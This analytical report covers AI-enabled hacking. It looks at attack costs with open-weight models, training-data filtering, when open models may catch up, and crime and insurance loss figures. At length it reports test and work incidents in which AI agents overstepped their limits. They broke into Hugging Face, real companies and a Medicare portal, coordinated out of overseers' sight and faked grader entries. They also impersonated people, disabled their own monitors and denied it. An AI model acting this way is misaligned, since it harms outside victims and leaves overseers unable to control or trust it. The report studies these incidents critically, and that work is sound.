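For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could pay for 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Whether that is a bargain depends on the chance of success:

average cost per success = cost per run ÷ chance of success

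If the cheap model succeeded once in 100 runs, each success would cost $119. If it succeeded once in 1,000, each would cost $1,190. If it always gets stuck at the same step, more runs won't help. The saving is more dependable on easier work. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

By the same formula, a break-in with Kimi K3.1 Pro costs about $140 if $42 is the price of one successful run, failed runs cost as much, and three runs in ten succeed. If AISI's figure already includes the failures, the cost is $42. Either way, the computing cost is well within the $1,000 that RAND allows for an amateur's whole operation. The prices for the open models in The Last Ones are estimates from the developers' advertised rates, and other suppliers may charge more or less.

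The Firefox result is the closest of these to a real attack. Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such fixes, and the model used them to find the flaws. It then built attacks that would let someone read a victim's files and steal saved passwords if the victim opened a web page. An attacker would still have to lure people to that page during the short time before the update. But even people who install every update immediately would be exposed, so Firefox's automatic updates protect users less well than they did before such models existed.

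### Taking attack material out of training

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before releasing it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model had become steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during training. Moonshot traced this to security-related material in the general data it used midway through training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming work.

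The company then compared the released model with a version trained on unfiltered data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. Each model received a program, its source code and a short hint, and had to take control of the program with its usual protections switched on. Within three attempts per task, the unfiltered version solved 90.5 per cent and the released one 81 per cent.

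The failure rate over three attempts doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but an attacker can partly make up for that by trying more times. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the chance of success on one attempt would be about 54 per cent for the unfiltered model and 43 per cent for the released, filtered one. Five attempts with the filtered model would then succeed more often than three with the unfiltered one. But some tasks may be beyond the filtered model however often it tries, so filtering probably helps a little more than this calculation implies.

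The small effect suggests that much of a model's hacking skill comes from general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without spoiling the product. The released model was still much better at these tasks than its predecessor. This filtered version also matched Mythos 5 in AISI's ranges and refused nothing there.

The effects of filtering may not last, either. In October, AISI tested filtering on open-weight protein models. It worked well and left other abilities intact, but its effects did not necessarily survive further training. Results from biology may not apply to hacking, but anyone who wants to train Kimi K3.1 Pro on more security material can find plenty in public.

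Moonshot's main defence of releasing the weights is that the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, so the release does not extend what the best AI can do. AISI's results are consistent with that, but they don't show whether attackers who couldn't use those closed models freely have gained something new.

### When December's capability could be downloadable

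The simplest projection adds a lag of four to seven months to the date of the closed model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, which gives mid-March to mid-June 2027. But GPT-6 Astra also beat Zero Energy, and AISI had published a separate test of that model by 28 September. Counting from then gives late January to late April. The last two strong open models had a five-month lag, which gives mid-April counting from the GPT-6.2 Astra release and late February counting from 28 September. According to Martin, NCSC thinks the abilities of today's best closed models are likely to reach open-weight models in 2027.

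The projection assumes that open models will match a large jump as quickly as they matched smaller ones. In July AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. By November Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5, a later model, so the estimate held that time. Zero Energy is another large jump, and there are very few cases so far to show that open models can match one.

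Open models could also improve more slowly than closed ones. If the length of task that closed models can do doubled every 4.7 months, and the length for open models doubled every eight, a five-month lag would grow to about ten months within a year. But the lag narrowed between 2025 and 2026, even as progress in closed models was speeding up.

When progress is faster, the same lag in months means a wider gap in ability. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every eight months, a model five months behind can do tasks about two-thirds as long as the leader's. If it doubles every 4.7 months, that model can do tasks less than half as long. Defenders who have the leading model therefore get a larger advantage than before, but no more time to use it.

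A handful of companies could delay the date. Only a few developers release open-weight models near the frontier, and any of them could hold one back, as Z.ai did for two weeks. A developer that expected a ban or wanted to charge for its best model might not publish the weights at all. Closed developers could also make their models harder to copy, though GLM-5.3 suggests that this would only delay a determined rival.

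Other developments could bring the date forward. If someone stole a closed model's weights, that would eliminate the lag. Better supporting software, larger computing budgets or extra training could also improve the performance of models people have already downloaded. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open models it tested in July, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An open model could therefore be able to break into something like Zero Energy before anyone demonstrates it.

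Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 44 high-end home graphics cards. Most small attackers would have to rent computers or pay a hosting company, which can watch for abuse and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a finding that models small enough for home hardware match the best AI within a year. If that held for hacking, a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra could be running on a home computer by November 2027. But the finding was about general ability, and a small model might fall further behind on a 15-hour attack than on the short questions in most tests.

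## What AI agents have attacked without being told to

The hacking skill that makes AI models useful to criminals has also caused damage that nobody intended. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real systems or people during tests. That autumn, Australia's government and OpenAI disclosed further cases, some of which began with routine work such as looking up health statistics or copying code. In almost every case, the agent was trying to finish an assigned task.

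### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had been getting round its controls for two months before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident goes back to 8 May, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from online documents. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent kept going and tried to break into an internal service that supplied software to the test machines.

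That attempt failed, but within days other agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation, were leaving each other notes on the same service. By 26 May some were using the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed, but the leaders who later handled the security problem did not know how significant the notes were.

In late June, agents taking a hacking test gained administrator control of the service, and on 4 July their activity brought it down. OpenAI removed their access, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had set up a new message board, and they were soon back on the internet.

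Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the new board by 13 July, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, which provide its service to customers. They took full control of at least one, obtained passwords and keys, and copied some internal data and four private collections of code. They also altered some private code, but the change never reached the working product.

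OpenAI found out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents. On 20 July they found that the agents held credentials that Hugging Face had replaced because of the break-in.

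By then the agents had broken into OpenAI's systems too. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. In a separate test on 19 July, another unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this behaviour. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

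(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them reason longer, and it gave some of them far more reasoning than its customers can buy. These two causes are hard to separate, because an agent with an easy task can finish before it has time to look for other agents.

The agents also tried to hide their cheating. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries, all minor, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the automated grader.

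This is the best-documented of the incidents, but the investigation had limits. The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined only the week of the attack. They had to rely on AI agents, which often made mistakes, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. This omission matters because other developers' tests showed that the wording of a task can make this kind of behaviour more or less likely.

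### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations. In August Anthropic found a seventh, from January, that its first search had missed. The seven runs make up four incidents, because Claude attacked the same company in four of them.

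All the tests came from one outside partner, Irregular. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also did not say which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic found out seven months later |
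| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | It carried on after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed | An automatic check removed the package after about an hour |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped after realising that the target was real |

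Mythos 5 uploaded its package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malicious code. The model had no prior information about the company, but it obtained the company's credentials and used them to get into one of its databases. This kind of harm can reach people with no connection to the intended target, because anyone can install what an agent publishes.

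According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, the two victim organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not detected the attacks.

### Why Anthropic changed its mind

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, so it treated everything it found as part of the exercise, and Anthropic called this arguably reasonable. The company was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

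Mythos 5's behavior made this explanation harder to accept. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026, which it took as a sign that the scene was staged. It did not reconsider whether the internet was real after that.

In a later assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

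The main evidence came from restarting Claude partway through the recorded runs and changing what it could see. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed the internet was fake, signs that the internet was real should have made it more cautious. Stronger signs made it more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So the false belief played a part, but a smaller one than Anthropic had first thought.

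When fresh copies of Mythos 5 were given individual pieces of evidence from the run without the preceding history, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. This suggests that the long effort to finish the task had distorted the model's judgement during the run.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clear instructions might therefore have prevented that incident, but would probably have done less to stop Mythos 5.

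The repeated runs also made the July findings less reassuring. The research model that had stopped on its own usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted it from the same point, so it may have stopped only by chance.

Newer models did better in a simulated copy of the PyPI scenario. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In each of those attempts, the newer models first described the environment as simulated, which was correct this time. The 30 per cent figure may therefore overstate how often they would act this way against a real company, or it may reflect the same habit of assuming that nothing is real.

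Anthropic revised its view within a few months of its first report, and it has given METR wide access to investigate all four incidents. Its first explanation relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and the company now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. The same caution applies to other developers' early accounts.

### The AI Security Institute's open connection

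AISI deliberately left its internet connection open so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, but AISI's *Incident Report* says that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's volunteers, then posed as several invented people to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

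AISI found no resulting harm, though it says some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. It also says that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. A busier or more trusting maintainer might have accepted the code, and everyone who used the project could then have installed it.

AISI's agent lied to people who had no connection with the test. This went further than the deception in OpenAI's tests, where agents mainly tried to fool a grading program. Nobody had told AISI's agent to deceive anyone. AISI had not forbidden deception because it thought models with safety training would not need that instruction.

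AISI contained the incident within about an hour of noticing unusual data leaving its systems, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

### Tasks with no proper way to finish

Several of these agents went beyond their permitted limits after the intended route failed. OpenAI's test contained tasks that may be impossible. Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's research model had trouble reaching their fictional targets, and the early version of Opus 4.6 could not abort. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. Anthropic says it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that both had no solution within the rules and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

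Agents can behave this way even when their task is possible, and an impossible task doesn't always lead to it. Some of AISI's agents had everything they needed to solve the task properly and still acted against outsiders. At OpenAI, most agents with unsolved tasks apparently never used the message board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, meaning at least 20,000. If it spread them evenly across the test, at least 4,400 had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 agents used the board.

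Developers can give an agent a way to report that it is stuck. They can also remove impossible tasks from a test, but not from ordinary work, where files go missing, websites block visitors and people ask for things that can't be done. The agent with the spreadsheet in May faced that kind of problem.

### Cases from training and everyday work

OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehaviour under a new disclosure policy in September. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covered the first six. According to Forlini, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by 16 October, the earliest from January and most from May or June. Later that month, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had weakened the systems that monitor them.

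The table includes some of the published cases, along with two that became known in other ways.

| Case | Where it arose | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki, from mid-May 2026 | Probably training | Made more than 15,000 edits with other agents |
| Hospital data, June | A research task marked by an automated grader | Downloaded 24 years of data from a government website that had blocked it |
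| Medicare portal, June | A health research task | Opened public and non-public files |
| Cryptocurrency, 26 June | Testing | Paid for something from a wallet that it had no permission to use |
| Security alerts, 3 October | Ordinary coding work | Switched off alerts while repairing a testing system |
| Agent's own monitor, 6 October | Ordinary coding work | Removed the monitor, then denied it |
| False reports, 6 October | Grading another model's test | Tried to upload fraudulent findings |

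The hospital case is worrying because the task did not call for hacking. An agent was gathering public data, and when the website refused its request, it found a way past the block. It questioned several times whether this was ethical, then went ahead. The automated grader marked some of the answers correct and others incorrect but did not consistently flag how the agent had obtained them, so it may have rewarded some of the misconduct.

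The agent that spent the cryptocurrency also dismissed its doubts. It reasoned that anybody could have taken the money, since the wallet's details were public, and that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

Australia's Medicare case had the largest political effect. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Portal, part of the public health insurance system, and opened public and non-public files. The agent was doing a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that three other government systems may have been compromised.

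The break-in happened in June, but the government did not hear about it until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that this was far too long (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He called the direct effects minor (Information Age, November, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts showing that the government's own slow handling caused some of the delay.

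OpenAI has not named the government website in the hospital case. It could be one of the Australian systems, so anyone adding up these incidents risks counting the same one twice.

The monitoring cases happened during everyday programming at OpenAI. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the agent that switched off the alerts had been told not to send messages on the company's chat app. It may have treated that instruction as permission to silence the alerts. The second agent removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. Zorz (2026) says in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that the cause is still unknown.

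OpenAI has not decided whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or trying to avoid oversight. Eagerness could explain why an agent removed a monitor that was in its way. It explains the false denial less well, although models also misreport their work by mistake. Neither agent is known to have harmed anyone outside the company. But a missing monitor makes other accidents harder to find, and OpenAI had seen several other agents start software with monitoring turned off.

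The list of 19 cases is incomplete. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says that OpenAI had known about the German wiki incident for weeks but kept quiet because it resembled others the company had already shared. Outside researchers made the incident public. The edits began in mid-May, when agents in OpenAI's training runs were starting to leave notes for one another, so training is the most likely source.

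A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites. At Vanderbilt University, they requested a single news page tens of thousands of times and, in the process, wrote one user's access key into a public log. The damage was small, but it affected people who had no part in OpenAI's tests.

### Why the rates can't be combined

In AISI's test, 8 per cent of runs led to unsanctioned action, compared with 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, in Anthropic's first search. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's, though both the test and the search involved the same model, Mythos 5.

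| What was counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models | 10 of 122 runs | 8% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 runs | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 of 35 runs | 3% |
| AISI, the other five models | 0 of 44 runs | 0% |
| Anthropic, first search | 6 of 141,006 runs | 0.004% |
| Anthropic, wider search | 7 runs in about 481 million transcripts | 0.0000015% |

Combining the AISI figures with those from Anthropic's first search gives a rate that describes neither set of tests. The combined rate, 16 in 141,128 or about one in 8,800, is low only because Anthropic searched far more runs than AISI carried out.

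Most of Anthropic's 141,006 runs may have had no chance of going wrong in this way. AISI gave every agent an open internet connection. Anthropic searched runs in which Claude could have had one, but most tests of this kind are sealed off from the internet. If only 100 of the runs had both an open connection and a task that Claude couldn't finish properly, the six bad runs would be 6 per cent of the risky ones, close to AISI's figure. If 10,000 runs had both, the rate would be 0.06 per cent. Anthropic has not published how many did.

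In a wider search, Anthropic looked through about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious. The apparent rate fell from one in 23,500 to about one in 69 million because the search covered more work in which this kind of accident was unlikely, not because Claude had become safer. The result is still useful evidence that such break-ins were rare across Anthropic's own tests and training.

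The two organisations also counted different things. Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude got into somebody's system without permission. AISI also counted failed attempts, including the most serious attempt it recorded, so its rate would be lower by Anthropic's standard.

The runs were also not independent. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. We could count AISI's cases as 19 actions, ten runs or a handful of episodes, and the Hugging Face attack as 700 agents or one incident.

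Comparisons within a single test are safer. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2 per cent of the time. They weren't independent, so the evidence that Mythos 5 is worse is weaker than that figure suggests, though it also did poorly in Anthropic's simulations. The five other models never acted out of bounds in 44 runs, but even a true rate of 6 per cent would produce a clean record about one time in 15.

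Figures from ordinary use are even harder to interpret. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, which found 698 incidents of "scheming" in more than 180,000 transcripts that people had shared on X, or about 0.4 per cent. But people share conversations because something odd happened, and the study counted many kinds of deceptive or disobedient behaviour, most of it far milder than a break-in. Reports rose almost fivefold in six months, which could reflect worse behaviour, more people using agents or more people looking for misbehaviour.

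### Whether it happens only with safeguards off

Developers stress that the break-ins happened without the protections their customers get, and there is good evidence that those protections help. OpenAI found that its ordinary ChatGPT set-up could reduce such behaviour more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

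Other protections were less reliable. A system that Anthropic uses to stop dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two of the three incidents. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because it relied on Mythos 5's own account and accepted its argument that nothing was real.

Even with "safeguards off", Anthropic's models had the safety training that is supposed to shape their behaviour wherever they run. Anthropic had removed mainly the outer layer of safeguards, which blocks requests for help with hacking. The incidents therefore show that the training was not enough by itself, and that customers depend on the outer layer more than they might assume.

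That layer screens for hacking, so filling in a spreadsheet or collecting hospital statistics would not trigger it at first. It might catch the agent later, when the agent starts attacking something, but it would then have to distinguish the attack from ordinary attempts to get an unresponsive website to work.

The first part of the claim, that agents attack outsiders only when somebody has given them a hacking exercise, is false, as the hospital and Medicare cases show. The second part, that serious break-ins happen only without the full protections of a commercial product, is so far consistent with the incidents described here. OpenAI's research tasks took place inside the company, probably without all of those protections, and the agents that disabled their monitoring did not attack anyone. No customer's agent in these incidents broke into another organisation on anything like the scale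 seen in July.

The October cases weaken the second idea, because the monitors were working until the agents turned them off. A customer can't assume that a safeguard in place at the start of a task will still be there at the end, at least if the agent has permission to change it.

The lack of known cases among customers is also weaker evidence than it seems. AISI wrote in August that there was no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, but OpenAI had not yet discovered some of its June incidents. It learned of three of the four cases it published in mid-October only in August or September. Anthropic needed two searches of records it controlled to find all of its own cases. A small firm would be less likely to notice that its agent had entered someone else's database, and the database's owner might be less likely to notice too.

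Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic rarely run models without safeguards, but laboratories normally do when measuring what a new model can do. Many people who download open-weight models will normally do so too. Some will be criminals. Others will be ordinary users who never set up monitoring and would not find out if an agent broke into somebody else's system to finish a routine task.

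## Which does more harm, counted and at worst

An incident count gives equal weight to an agent that opens a public file and a criminal who halts a carmaker's production lines. To compare the harm from misuse and accidents, we also need to know what they cost. Several organisations publish figures for crime involving AI, although most of the losses they count came from scams. Hardly anyone has estimated the cost of accidents by AI agents.

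### What the AI crime figures count

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) covers 602 organisations that suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The much-quoted one-in-four share was 56 per cent higher than a year earlier, which implies an earlier share of about 16 per cent. AI-enabled breaches cost $6 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

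IBM's category of AI attacks is broad. According to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), 45 per cent of them were deepfake impersonations, in which an attacker fakes a real person's voice or face. AI-enabled malware and AI-written phishing made up 19 per cent each. In the deepfake and phishing attacks, nearly two-thirds of the total, AI helped to fool a person and may have done none of the hacking that followed.

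The figure also depends on what victims noticed. According to FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), it is the share of attacked organisations that reported an AI-driven attack. Someone who took a call from a fake chief executive may work out that AI was involved, but it is much harder to tell whether AI wrote the code used to break into a server. IBM's count could therefore easily miss help with writing code, which is the help that matters most to an unskilled hacker.

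Part of the extra $1 million per breach may reflect which organisations the attackers chose rather than their use of AI. IBM found that AI attacks were concentrated in finance and energy, and the average breach in finance cost $6.3 million.

The other common figure, $893 million in AI-related losses, comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). It is the total from 22,364 complaints from the public that mentioned AI.

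| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses reported as AI-related |
|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8.65 billion | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million |
| Data breaches | $435 million | $4.3 million |
| Malware, botnets and SIM swaps | $51 million | $2 million |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 |

An investment scam doesn't require an intrusion, because the victim sends the money. The FBI groups the crimes in the last three rows together as cyber threats, and their AI-related losses come to $6.3 million, or 0.7 per cent of the $893 million. Some intrusions will be in other categories, because criminals often hack a mailbox before sending a false invoice from it. Adding all business email compromise and all personal data breaches brings the total to about $55 million, which is still only 6 per cent.

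Much of the $893 million probably didn't go to low-resource actors. About three-quarters of it involved cryptocurrency, and the FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to organised criminal businesses in Southeast Asia, which have plenty of staff and use trafficked people as forced labour.

The true losses are certainly higher, since many victims never complain and others don't realise that AI was involved. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports the Consumer Federation of America's estimate that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion. The federation seems to have multiplied the FBI's figure by about seven, which is also the ratio of its total for all scams to the FBI's total. The estimate is a correction for under-reporting, so it provides no separate evidence about AI.

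The IBM and FBI figures measure how much crime involved AI. Neither organization estimated what the same criminals would have stolen without it, so the figures don't show how much AI added to the thefts.

### Ransomware and insurance claims

The FBI's figure of zero losses from AI-related ransomware is not a believable measure of harm. Sixteen people or organisations reported such attacks, but the FBI says its ransomware loss figures don't normally include lost business, wages, equipment or the cost of outside help. Some victims also don't report a loss figure.

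Payments to criminals are better documented. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* (2026) reports that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found about $820 million in ransom payments for 2025. That is 25 times the FBI's figure for all ransomware losses, which covers only complaints made to the FBI. But victims can lose far more than criminals earn. A single attack that year, on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, did more than $2.5 billion of economic damage, three times the total payments Chainalysis traced.

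Chainalysis also found that the number of attacks criminals claimed rose by half while the share of victims who paid fell to 28 per cent. One reason it gives is that police broke up several large gangs, leaving many smaller groups whose malware is often badly made. This fits the sceptics' view that more small attackers need not mean more criminal income. But victims have to pay for recovery whether or not they pay the ransom. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations that had been hit, put the average recovery cost at $1.7 million.

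Even the size of a typical ransom is uncertain. Sophos, a security company, surveyed organisations with IT or security managers and found a median payment of $769,000. Chainalysis, which counts the payments it can trace, found a median of $59,565. The two figures probably cover different victims, and neither median measures how many of the attackers used AI.

Insurers can see losses that victims don't report to the police. The *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) from Resilience, an insurer, lists no losses in the first half of 2026 from AI-specific attacks, including the misuse of AI agents, and no claims that pointed to a fully automated attack. About 85 per cent of losses began with someone being deceived, up from 18 per cent two years earlier, and Resilience thinks AI has made the deception more convincing. Its customers have average revenues of about $2 billion, though, so its claims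 are a poor guide to the small firms and town halls that low-skilled attackers often hit.

This may have changed since June. Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May (Claims Journal, 2026, *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows*). Japan's largest property insurers also reported a sharp rise in claims (Sano, 2026, *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers*). In Israel, the security company Sygnia reached the limit of what its teams could handle at the end of October (Satter, 2026, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*).

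Three separate signs of a rise are hard to dismiss, but the evidence that AI caused it is weaker. A Marsh executive said that "we could attribute AI to a significant number of these", which is an informed judgement, not a measurement. Two fortnights of data are also too few to establish a trend. If one supplier's breach led 40 clients to report an incident, that would account for most of the difference.

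### What accidents have cost

There appears to be no published estimate of the cost of the break-in at Hugging Face, let alone of all accidents by AI agents. The nearest thing comes from the insurer Allianz, which now sorts AI losses into four types, as Martin Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*. In a "direct" loss, the AI system itself causes the harm. In an "accelerated" loss, AI increases the scale of a harm such as fraud or a cyberattack. "Related" losses come mostly from lawsuits and poor governance, and "dependency" losses occur when an organisation can't cope without a system that has failed.

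The direct losses would include break-ins by runaway agents, but Allianz's example is a truck crash in which a driver-assistance system allegedly missed a vehicle in its blind spot. Allianz says a case like this could cost the industry about $100 million. It also says confirmed AI losses are still fairly low but probably the "tip of the iceberg", because most insurers file AI losses under older headings such as cyber or product liability.

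A rough ceiling on the cost of known accidents is $100 million, which assumes that agents caused 20 breaches, each as costly as the average in IBM's study. That is 4 per cent of the damage from the attack on Jaguar Land Rover. The real figure is probably much lower, because the agents didn't demand ransoms or sell what they took, and several of the cases were minor.

Even on cautious assumptions, AI-assisted crime has almost certainly done more counted harm than AI accidents have. If half the breaches in IBM's study were malicious, about 75 of them involved AI, at a combined cost of about $450 million. IBM studied only a small sample of the world's breaches, while the 20 accidents are meant to represent all the known ones. It is much less certain that low-resource hackers alone have done more harm than accidents, because none of these sources separates their attacks from those of gangs and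 states.

### The worst cases so far

Totals for ordinary years are a poor guide to how bad a single event could be. The past computer security incidents in the table give some idea, though none involved an AI agent. The damage figures are estimates made at the time or soon after, and some are little better than guesses.

| Event | Who caused it | Estimated damage | Why it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
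| Morris worm, November 1988 | A graduate student | $100,000 to $10 million | Many machines ran software with the same flaws |
| Mirai, 2016 | Three men aged about 20 | No reliable total | Cameras and routers kept their factory passwords |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | North Korea, according to Britain and the US | Hundreds of millions to $4 billion | Many Windows computers lacked a fix |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russian military intelligence | $10 billion | It began in an update to Ukrainian accounting software |
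| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | A security company, by mistake | Over $5 billion | Millions of computers received the same faulty file |

Robert Morris wanted his worm to spread quietly. It checked whether a machine was already infected, but he worried that administrators would fake the answer, so he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. That rate was far too high, and the copies slowed machines to a halt. Releasing the worm was misuse, but most of the damage came from his mistake in choosing the rate. It is an early example of one skilled person with no money causing more harm than he intended.

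The Mirai malware better supports the fear of small groups. Its creators took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices and used them to flood websites with traffic. They published the code at the end of September 2016. Within a month, somebody else used it against Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter and Netflix hard to reach for much of a day. In November, another person tried to take over home routers with a modified version and crashed about 900,000 belonging to Deutsche Telekom customers. Once the code was public, Mirai's creators could not have stopped either attack. Still, the victims mostly lost hours or days of service and did not have to rebuild their networks.

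The two attacks of 2017, NotPetya and WannaCry, did more lasting damage. Both used EternalBlue, the tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. NotPetya's first targets were in Ukraine, but it spread through the internal networks of international companies with offices there. The shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck each lost hundreds of millions of dollars. WannaCry might have been worse if Marcus Hutchins, the security expert quoted earlier, had not found a way to switch it off within hours. The attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransoms.

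A skilled small attacker with a good AI model may no longer have to wait for a government's hacking tools to leak, as small attackers had to in 2017.

Attackers without a state behind them can also do billions of dollars of damage. In May 2000, a student in Manila released the ILOVEYOU worm, hoping to steal passwords to get online without paying. It reached tens of millions of computers. Estimates of the cost ran to $10 billion, though these were quick guesses and consisted largely of lost working time. A loose alliance of mostly young hackers claimed responsibility for the Jaguar Land Rover attack. If the claim is true, a group near the edge of this report's definition of low-resource did $2.5 billion of damage by halting work at one company and its suppliers.

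An accident can be just as costly. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its security software a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines stopped flights, hospitals cancelled surgery and banks could not process payments. CeSIA's *Misuse Risks*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, puts the damage at over $5 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many of the machines by hand. The software had deep access to each computer, and the company had not sent the file to a small group of customers first.

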